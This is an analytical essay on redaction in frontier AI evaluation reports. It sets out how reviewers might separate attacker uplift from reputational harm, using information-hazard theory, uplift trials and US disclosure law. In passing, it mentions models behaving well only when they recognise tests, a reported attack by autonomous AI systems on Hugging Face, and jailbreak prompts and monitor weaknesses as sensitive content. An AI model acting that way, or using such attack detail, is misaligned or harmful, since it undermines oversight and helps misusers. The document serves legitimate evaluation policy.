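# Telling security-sensitive detail from reputationally damaging results in AI evaluation findings

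## Who decides what is published from an AI evaluation

A frontier model evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable AI models of its time. It may measure what the model can do (such as plan laboratory work with a virus or break into a computer network), how it behaves when it has the opportunity to misbehave, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training or a filter on its answers. The developer, the company that built the model, runs many of these tests itself. Evaluators are outside people and organizations that run their own tests or review the developer's claims about risk.

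OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts this outside work into three kinds: evaluators test a model with their own methods, evaluators review the developer's methods and evidence, or subject experts try the model on realistic tasks and grade its help. For GPT-5, outside evaluators examined long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other things. Testers in biology and cybersecurity had access to versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

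Much of an evaluator's skill goes into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and other methods to draw out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task when given a plain prompt may succeed with a search tool and twenty attempts. Readers therefore can't easily interpret a score unless they know how much effort the evaluator put into elicitation. But readers who know the exact method can often reproduce the result.

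### The layers of a report

Evaluation reports differ in form, but most of their contents fall into six layers, from the most general to the most specific.

1. The overall rating. In its August update on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI wrote that neither of two models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.
2. Scores, such as the share of tasks a model completed, or the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time.
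3. A description of the method. OpenAI, in its guidance on third-party evaluations, asks reports to specify the claim under test and the "harness", the surrounding setup of tools and controls through which a model acts. A description can stay very general: the GPT-5.6 update mentions only that OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort.
4. The elicitation recipe, which is the elicitation described fully enough for someone else to repeat it: exact prompts, tools, training data, number of tries.
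5. Transcripts of what the model wrote and did, sometimes with its chain of thought.
6. The test items themselves and any hazardous answers, such as a correct solution to a problem in handling a dangerous virus.

From here on, "overall result" means a conclusion, rating or aggregate score that can be stated without the method or examples behind it. Overall results come from the top two layers. The lower layers contain the detail needed to check the evaluator's work or copy it, so a sceptical scientist and an attacker would ask for many of the same pages.

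### Between the finding and the public

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many of these risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weak evidence.

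Evaluators now work inside AI developers, where they may see unreleased models, versions without safeguards, source code, training data and the records of internal monitoring. A leak of any of these could do damage, so developers keep them on company machines in company offices, sometimes without an internet connection, and have evaluators sign a nondisclosure agreement. Before an evaluator publishes a finding made there, a release reviewer has to read the draft and decide what it can include. The reviewer may work for the developer, the evaluator or neither. The reviewer's main tool is redaction, the removal or rewording of a passage before publication.

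In practice, the release reviewer often answers to the developer. This is partly because developers have mostly given evaluators access voluntarily, which lets them set the terms. There is also a legitimate reason for the arrangement, which is that the developer's staff know best which technical facts their rivals lack.

The contract extracts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to submit their work for written approval before any publication. "Confidential Information" covered the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them, so any finding made by using an unreleased model was confidential, whatever its subject. OpenAI said it reviewed work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause did not require it to give a reason for refusing approval.

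OpenAI appears to have used its review power with restraint in at least one case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the cuts changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. This account comes from only one party to the agreement, though METR had more reason to complain than OpenAI did.

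### Three grounds for a cut

Hardly anyone disputes that security is a ground for withholding detail. OpenAI had subject experts test a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, harmful or not, with their own biological scenarios and note where it gave material help with specific steps. A full transcript could contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to block. Such a passage is security-sensitive detail because releasing it would give meaningful uplift to someone intending harm. Uplift is how much a piece of information raises that person's chance of success, compared with what is already public.

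Commercial secrecy covers information that is valuable because competitors lack it and could use it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relied on this ground when it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic argued that the material could speed up other developers.

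A reputationally damaging result is a finding that harms the developer only by making people who learn it think less of the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to a pure example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It is hard to see how an attacker or a rival laboratory could use that finding, which mainly gives readers a reason to doubt the developer's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR still published the finding in bold at the top of its summary.

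Developers openly cite security and commercial sensitivity as reasons to withhold information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot share everything because some information could help malicious actors or "is commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It did not list reputation, which would be an awkward reason for a developer to give. A company that wants to remove an embarrassing passage therefore has to give another reason, and security is the most convenient. Readers cannot test that claim without seeing the passage. Even an honest explanation of why the passage is dangerous may reveal some of the dangerous information, so refusing to explain looks responsible.

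Both kinds of content can also appear in the same sentence. Suppose an evaluator writes that a safeguard failed in nine out of ten attempts once the tester had reworded the request in a certain way. The failure rate embarrasses the developer and the rewording helps an attacker, so a reviewer who deletes the whole sentence can truthfully cite security. Reviewers can cut too much in good faith. A reviewer who lets something dangerous through may share the blame for what follows, while one who cuts too much will seldom hear about it. Staff who helped build a model may also sincerely consider its failures more dangerous to describe than an outsider would.

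It is hard to know how often developers use security as a cover for withholding damaging results, because the public never sees a result that has been successfully relabelled as security-sensitive. When Anthropic made its heavy cuts in November 2026, however, it cited rivals rather than attackers. Commercial secrecy can hide damaging results just as a security pretext can.

### The terms since October 2026

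Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their arrangements with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff work with company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides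 whether a passage falls within a category. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic has no veto.

The last of those terms matters most here. Without a veto, Anthropic cannot stop a report from appearing, but it still reviews every sentence that might fit a category before release, and the categories stay narrow only if the company interprets them narrowly. It is also unclear how narrow they are. In the redaction notes on both of its November reports, METR described a right for Anthropic to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a short list of sensitive subjects. Those assessments may have had separate terms.

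METR did keep one right, which was to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A published note of this sort is a redaction statement. Its second part concerns materiality, meaning whether a redacted passage matters to a conclusion that readers are asked to accept. METR had used a redaction statement earlier in the year, in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a note that, except where the text indicates otherwise, no further redactions were important to its conclusions.

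OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four "embedded assessors", each with its own task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the two plan a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
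- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors publish under their own names, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and may ask for a delay before publication.

Apollo Research's announced terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)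 calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more restrictive arrangement. OpenAI receives the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

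Apollo's clause is the only one of these terms that deals with motive. It forbids cutting material for a particular reason, so a developer can comply by giving a different reason for the same cut. Nobody can evade Transluce's rule on internal models, because it depends on which model the evaluator tested, but it suppresses harmless and embarrassing findings along with dangerous ones.

Critics have mostly compared the two programmes on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same article, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to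 deepen the relationships. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but judged that it fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part in it looked much like contract work.

Anthropic's fuller access has not satisfied everyone either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the terms appeared, answers its own question with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Requiring irrevocable authority seems to me too strict a test for a body whose main power is to publish, but the point about revocation also applies to redaction. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill for next year's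 access has a reason not to dispute the removal of a sentence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is young and has no settled methods of measurement, so readers given an evaluator's verdict without the evidence must rely on a judgement they cannot inspect. Better access would not solve this problem. If Cotra is right, redactions below the top layers do more harm than they would in a mature field, where readers could at least assume that the method was standard. Anthropic concedes part of this. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a House of Commons committee, accepted that the company's cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

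Under any of these agreements, a release reviewer will eventually have to decide whether to publish a passage that the developer objects to. A usable rule would lead two reviewers, working separately with the same passage and the same knowledge of what is already public, to the same decision. The decision would also be the same whether the developer described its objection as a matter of embarrassment, competition or security.

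## What makes a detail security-sensitive

A developer and an evaluator who disagree about a passage need a definition of sensitivity that does not depend on how either of them feels about it. The best-known vocabulary comes from Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, a philosopher's catalogue of the ways in which true information can do damage. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Four of the types in the catalogue describe ways in which an evaluation report could help an attacker:

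- A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without any detailed specification. Sometimes the mere demonstration that something is possible helps, because others then know that the attempt is worth making.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless routes to choose from, and a report that singles out the best ones saves much of the search.
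- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate. Bostrom has in mind bad role models, and mentions firms whose rivals copy their processes. A record of how a tester organised a successful attack from start to finish would be a close parallel.

Bostrom's catalogue also includes the "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or "reputational damage" when embarrassing facts come out, and notes that such damage can cost firms billions of dollars. An "intellectual property hazard" is the risk that a rival obtains a firm's secrets. A developer could therefore truthfully call a passage an information hazard whether it cut the passage for security, commercial secrecy or embarrassment, so the term cannot settle a dispute about redaction. Bostrom set out to list harms and left the benefits of information for others to weigh.

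Bostrom notes that a criminal faces an information hazard if the police learn where he is, though everyone else may be better off. A definition of security-sensitive detail must therefore consider who suffers the harm. It must include harm to the people an attacker might hurt and exclude harm to the developer's reputation.

### Sensitivity as uplift

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, supply the other half of the definition. They argue that a piece of information carries a high risk only if it gives a significant capacity to cause harm "over what is already widely available". Uplift is this difference. Let K stand for everything that is already public and d for the detail in question. Then:

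**uplift(d) = Σᵢ nᵢ × [Pᵢ(success | K + d) − Pᵢ(success | K)] × Hᵢ**

For each kind of actor i, the formula multiplies the number of people of that kind who would try to cause harm (n) by the amount the detail adds to their chance of success (the difference between the two values of P) and by the harm a success would do (H). It then adds up the results for all the kinds of actor.

The formula separates kinds of actor because the same detail can be useless to one and decisive for another. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Actors also differ in what they can work out for themselves. Publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but it may do more if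 they are many and unskilled, because most of them might never have found it alone.

Public knowledge, K, includes tools as well as documents. An answer that a freely available AI model gives to anyone who asks is part of K, so a detail can stop being sensitive without anyone publishing it.

"Success" also needs a definition, and H has to match it. If success means getting past a safeguard, most successes will cause no harm, because the person still has to understand the answer, obtain materials and carry out the work. H is then the average harm across all successes, including those that cause none. A developer who instead multiplies the number of people who could defeat a safeguard by the death toll of a pandemic overstates the expected harm, because most of those people would fail at a later step.

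Publishing can also draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological programme. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which builds its estimates from much the same factors, distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (larger and better defended victims). The formula can cover all three if we count everyone who would try after publication, give those who would otherwise have stayed away a starting probability of zero, and treat a larger victim as a separate kind of success with its own H.

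The formula gives an amount of uplift, but it doesn't set the threshold at which uplift becomes "meaningful", as security-sensitive detail requires. Developers' own rules also leave the threshold undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for relying on "material uplift" without specifying how much counts as material. No level of uplift is a natural cut-off, so someone has to choose one, preferably before anyone knows which passages will exceed it.

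### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and a safeguard is meant to stop them. An evaluator's draft report contains both a prompt that defeats the safeguard and the sentence "the safeguard failed in 12 of 200 trials". All figures in this example are invented.

| What would-be misusers know | Share who get past the safeguard | Successes | Added by publishing |
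|---|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge only | 0.5% | 5 | none |
| Public knowledge and the failure count | 0.6% | 6 | 1 |
| Public knowledge and the working prompt | 20% | 200 | 195 |

The failure count is the part that would embarrass the developer, but publishing it helps attackers only slightly. They learn that the safeguard can fail and that about one attempt in seventeen got through, so a few will keep trying when they would otherwise have given up. Publishing the prompt removes the need to search. The average harm per success, H, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and publishing the prompt does 195 times as much damage as publishing the count.

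The reviewer needs H again to decide whether one extra success is acceptable. Even one might matter if the safeguard blocks help with a pandemic virus, while 195 would be no concern if it blocks rude jokes. A few overall results also provide serious uplift by themselves. The reviewer should therefore record the second figure as small rather than round it to zero.

Small changes to the example alter the result a great deal. If only one in fifty people who get past the safeguard can use the answer, publishing the prompt leads to about four more people with usable help, and publishing the failure count leads to 0.02 more. If the developer repairs the weakness before the report appears, so that the prompt works no better than those already in circulation, the prompt's uplift falls to zero and the reviewer can publish it.

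### What drives the numbers

Specificity matters because it determines how much work remains for the reader. Anyone can paste a working prompt into a chat window, while a remark that "role-play sometimes helps" leaves most of the work undone. More skilled readers need less specificity, however. In Bostrom's example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

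Novelty is the gap between the detail and K. Evidence from software suggests that this gap has measurable effects. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the report. Novelty is still hard to judge, because a fact can be public without being noticed, which is the idea behind Bostrom's attention hazard. Attackers may also need less than defenders assume. Peter Swire, a law professor who has written on disclosure, conceded in a comment on security specialist Adam Shostack's blog that if attackers can try repeatedly and need only rough information, more of them already have enough, and there is less reason to withhold the rest.

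A detail also helps only people who don't already have it. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown, and the hardest piece is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical skill that no paper describes. In 2001, a group of Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Lewis and colleagues treat that insight as a larger piece than the genetic sequence of a new toxin, because past weapons programmes had found it hard to spread even highly lethal toxins. By the same reasoning, even the best instructions for a later step are of little use to someone who can't complete an earlier one.

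Whether the weakness still exists can outweigh every other factor. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but later ones hear about it and step over it. If the defender fills it in and digs a new one elsewhere, what trespassers know about the old pit becomes worthless. Similarly, details of a safeguard weakness are of little use to attackers once it has been repaired.

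AI developers cannot always fix a weakness that a detail reveals. They can change a filter on a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Blocking one prompt may also leave a similar one working. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list the possibility of adequate defences among the factors that decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They accept that disclosing software flaws often favours the defence, but warn against assuming the same of AI research. A reviewer should therefore test a developer's claim that a weakness has been fixed or cannot be fixed. A harmless detail can also become dangerous over time, so Lewis and colleagues advise reviewers to consider whether a technique that the detail depends on will soon become cheap.

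### The contents of an evaluation report

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to apply this reasoning to a case closely resembling the invented example, a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it would normally refuse. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) published aggregate failure rates and a general account of their method in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They withheld the exact prompts, reusable templates, procedures for transforming a request, code and detailed configurations, and kept the underlying evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

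Prompts that defeat safeguards usually give attackers more uplift than anything else in a report, because they are specific, ready to use, and replace a skill that many attackers lack. A template is more dangerous than a single prompt because it works for many requests and may still work after developers fix the model's response to any one of them.

The sensitivity of an elicitation recipe depends on who could carry it out. A recipe for getting dangerous work out of a model that anyone can download gives uplift to anyone who reads it, but one that requires a version of the model without safeguards, which exists only on the developer's machines, is almost useless to an attacker. It may still interest a rival laboratory, but that is a commercial objection. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the people the developer fears could carry out the recipe, rather than accept that all elicitation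 methods are sensitive.

Whether a hazardous answer is security-sensitive also depends on its novelty. A correct answer that appears in any textbook is not novel, however alarming it looks in a transcript. An answer is sensitive when it solves a problem that capable people get stuck on. Transcripts of failed attempts usually provide much less uplift, though readers can learn the correct approach from one in which an expert corrects the model's mistakes.

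A test question, even without its answer, can create an attention hazard by showing which step specialists consider hard. But much of the reason to keep test questions secret is unrelated to attackers. Once the questions are public, later models may train on them, and the test would no longer measure what it was meant to. Maple and colleagues give both reasons for withholding their attacks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran into the problem when a few of their participants found questions from two published tests online, and stopped collecting data on one of the tests early. Protecting a test is a good reason to withhold its questions, but the reviewer should record the reason as test protection, not security.

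A laboratory's defences differ in how well they work once an attacker knows about them. Swire contrasts the hidden pit with a high wall, which works even when the attacker can see it, and with a hidden camera, which may keep working through many attacks as long as nobody learns where it is. Passwords, unrepaired holes in a network and the exact rule that triggers an internal monitor are like the pit or the camera, because publishing them destroys their value or invites an attack. The statement that a monitor missed a third of test cases before an overhaul describes a weakness that the developer has since fixed. If the developer has not overhauled the monitor, even that general statement gives some help to an insider deciding whether to risk an attack.

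A redaction can itself reveal information. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, and Lewis and colleagues add that a public dispute over whether to release something draws attention to it. Rewording a passage is safer than blacking out part of it when the black bar would show an attacker exactly which sentence to try to reconstruct.

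### Why the value of publishing stays out of the formula

The formula does not include the benefits of publication. A reviewer has to weigh those separately, after estimating the uplift. Swire's work on computer security shows why. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire began a 2004 article with two slogans that seem to contradict each other: "there is no security through obscurity", which programmers like to repeat, and "loose lips sink ships", from wartime posters. Swire's answer was to ask separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

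Disclosing a detail can help mainly attackers, mainly defenders, both or neither. Details of a military base's defences help attackers a great deal and defenders hardly at all. Open-source programmers assume that attackers gain little from seeing their code and that outside experts will find and repair its flaws. A warning about a flaw that thousands of separate organisations have to repair helps both sides a great deal. Facts that are already public help neither side much.

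If a reviewer used only a net score, benefit minus harm, the last two cases could both come out near zero. But the warning needs careful handling, perhaps private notice to the organisations at risk and a delay before publication, and the public fact needs none. A net score would also let each side of a dispute change the label by changing its estimate of the finding's benefit. A developer who thought a finding worthless could call it sensitive because of slight uplift, and an evaluator who thought it vital could deny that a working attack was dangerous.

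Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. For that reason, the journal agreed to their request to publish without depositing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. This kept the sequence from attackers, but it also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received the organism, their findings contradicted the original report on both the sequence and the antitoxins, and showed that the danger was smaller than it had looked. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote called it unethical to impede research competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

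The case complicates another principle from Lewis and colleagues, that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution. They defend it by arguing that underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. This is persuasive when the worst plausible outcome is a catastrophe, but much weaker for a failure count, where even a pessimistic estimate of the uplift is small and a developer can always point to more uncertainty. The reviewer should ask how bad the outcome could plausibly be, which is a narrower question than whether anyone can rule out harm. Lewis and colleagues also say that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable.

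After writing about what society should want, Swire turned in his second paper to what the owner of a system will want. In *New paper on theory of disclosure for security & competitive reasons*, Swire (2005) told a security mailing list that incentives to disclose depend on "largely independent" assessments of security and competitive advantage. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* calls the corresponding motives the "security motive" and the "competitive motive". If the two are independent, a developer's strong wish to keep a detail secret is little evidence of how much uplift the detail would give. Swire had already predicted in a 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power would hide more than is good for society. A developer with sole access to an unreleased model has that kind of monopoly over information about it.

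### Whether anyone can measure uplift

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how much attackers learn from a disclosure. Swire agreed in the exchange with Shostack that this is often hard to estimate. In AI, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare how well people perform with access to a model against a group with only ordinary resources such as web search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes safety evaluations for rarely measuring this difference. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several are tiny, including one laboratory study with eight participants and another with ten. Some found no significant uplift, while a trial of Claude Opus 4 found that people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as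 those without it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger laboratory trial. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

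This result does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

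Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to work on them, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that specialists had also taken, the novices with AI did better than the specialists. The two trials' results are compatible because Zhang's participants mostly lacked knowledge and reasoning, which a model can supply, while Hong's also lacked hands-on laboratory skill. Both groups in Hong's laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Uplift depends on which step a person is missing, so a reviewer can't apply either trial's figure to biology in general. Neither trial covers the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

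Both trials measured the effect of having a model, while a reviewer has to judge the effect of reading a passage, usually in less than eight weeks. Whether an experiment is possible depends on the size of the effect. Under the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm), an experiment with the earlier example's invented success rates would need about 40 people in each group to distinguish 0.5% from 20%, but roughly 86,000 in each to distinguish 0.5% from 0.6%.

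So no realistic experiment will confirm that a failure count adds exactly one success in a thousand. But a reviewer mainly needs to know whether a passage is more like the failure count or the working prompt, and for safeguards that is easy to test. The evaluator can run the prompt a hundred times against the current version of the model and ask a few dozen testers who haven't seen the prompt to get past the safeguard using whatever they find online.

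The other terms remain estimates: how many people would try, what they already know, where they would get stuck next, and how much harm a success would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses expert estimates for such terms, but these can be wrong. Before the results of Hong and colleagues' trial were known, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large difference they expected did not appear. One trial cannot prove that experts generally overestimate uplift, but it is a reason not to treat the opinion of a developer's specialists as a measurement.

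*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends defining uplift from an explicit model of the risk. A reviewer can apply this by writing down who would use the passage, for which step, and to do what. Two reviewers may then differ by a factor of three on how many people would use a working prompt, yet still both judge the prompt far more sensitive than the failure count. They are more likely to reach opposite decisions about a passage that gives a small advantage to a few very capable people who could do enormous harm, because that decision depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, and neither number comes from an experiment.

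Hong and colleagues had to make this kind of judgement about their own paper. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing it and gave permission. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, which helped fund the trial.

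## What makes a result merely damaging to a developer's reputation

A result is merely damaging to a developer's reputation when all the harm it causes comes from people believing something true about the developer and acting on it. Customers may leave, investors may sell, regulators may open an inquiry, and engineers may decide to work elsewhere. These losses can be large even when the passage gives attackers no meaningful uplift.

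Misuse can cause harm without changing anyone's opinion of the developer. A criminal can use a prompt that defeats a safeguard, and a competitor can copy a training method. One way to distinguish this kind of harm from reputational damage is to imagine that the passage leaks to a single reader who tells no one. If the passage contains a working jailbreak and the reader is a criminal, people may get hurt. But a reader who learns only that the developer missed its own safety target can do almost nothing with that information, because reputational damage depends on how many people hear the news and care about it.

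The size of the loss doesn't affect the classification. A finding that cuts a company's share price by a tenth is still only reputationally damaging if investors sold because they believed it. A rival might quote the finding in an advertisement, but this hurts the developer only if customers believe the advertisement, so the harm is still reputational.

Several common findings in evaluation reports belong mostly or wholly in this category:

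- **The developer failed its own threshold.** METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning line is an example.
- **The model scored below a rival's.** Customers may switch. If the score measures safeguards, an attacker also learns which of the two models to try first, so the reviewer should estimate that uplift before calling the result harmless.
- **A safeguard did not work.** The failure rate usually belongs here, but a prompt that still defeats the safeguard does not.
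- **The evaluator had too little time.** Neither an attacker nor a competitor can do anything with the fact that a team had three days with the model. Readers need to know it, however, because it affects how far they should trust every other result in the report.

### Embarrassment in American secrecy law

The United States government has had to distinguish embarrassing information from dangerous information in its own records. Section 1.7(a) of Executive Order 13526 prohibits officials from classifying information to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". It also bars them from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to restrain competition. President Obama issued the order in December 2009, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, an undated guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lists it as the order now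 in force.

An earlier White House order on classification, from 1982, had almost the same list. An unofficial copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification prohibitions* also applies the ban to nuclear secrets, and adds that officials may not classify information to withhold it if it concerns only the environment or public or worker health and safety.

Officials have not always obeyed the rule, and its wording leaves a gap even when they do. The phrase "in order to" makes the rule depend on the official's purpose, so an official who is both embarrassed by a document and worried about its effect on security can classify it and truthfully cite security. The clause on unfavourable findings in Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has the same gap.

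American courts found a firmer test in a dispute over business records. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request records from federal agencies, but Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that companies have given to the government. In the late 1970s, manufacturers were selling artificial lenses for cataract patients while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still studying the lenses' safety. A consumer group asked for the safety data, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions, and the FDA refused to release much of it, claiming it consisted of trade secrets.

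In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected the FDA's definition of a trade secret, which covered any information that gave a business an advantage over competitors who lacked it. When asked, the government's lawyer could not give an example of confidential commercial information that fell outside this definition. The court limited trade secrets to things such as the formulas and processes a company uses to make its products, which excluded reports of injured patients.

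The manufacturers could still keep the data secret by showing that release would cause "substantial harm" to their competitive position. In its final footnote, the court adopted a legal scholar's definition of that harm as only "harm flowing from the affirmative use of proprietary information by competitors". Harm from unhappy customers or employees, or from embarrassing publicity about, for example, violations of safety laws, did not count. The court therefore disregarded the parts of the manufacturers' evidence that described other injuries.

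This definition classifies harm by its route, and a judge can apply it without finding out anyone's motive. The appeals court still allowed most of the files to be withheld and sent seven documents back for further review. The lower court had found that disclosure would give competitors the benefit of expensive research and testing for free. A record of patients' injuries could both embarrass a manufacturer and be useful to its competitors.

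The same court faced a harder case sixteen years later, when the consumer group sought records of drug trials that companies had abandoned. The D.C. Circuit (1999) reviewed a finding that releasing the records would cause the drug company Schering substantial competitive harm. As the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported, the court let the FDA withhold reports of early tests that had ended in deaths or serious injuries. A competitor who knows which compound failed can avoid spending money on it. An AI developer could similarly argue that an account of a failed safety technique would save its rivals some work. Calling a result embarrassing therefore does not rebut a claim of commercial secrecy, which must be examined separately.

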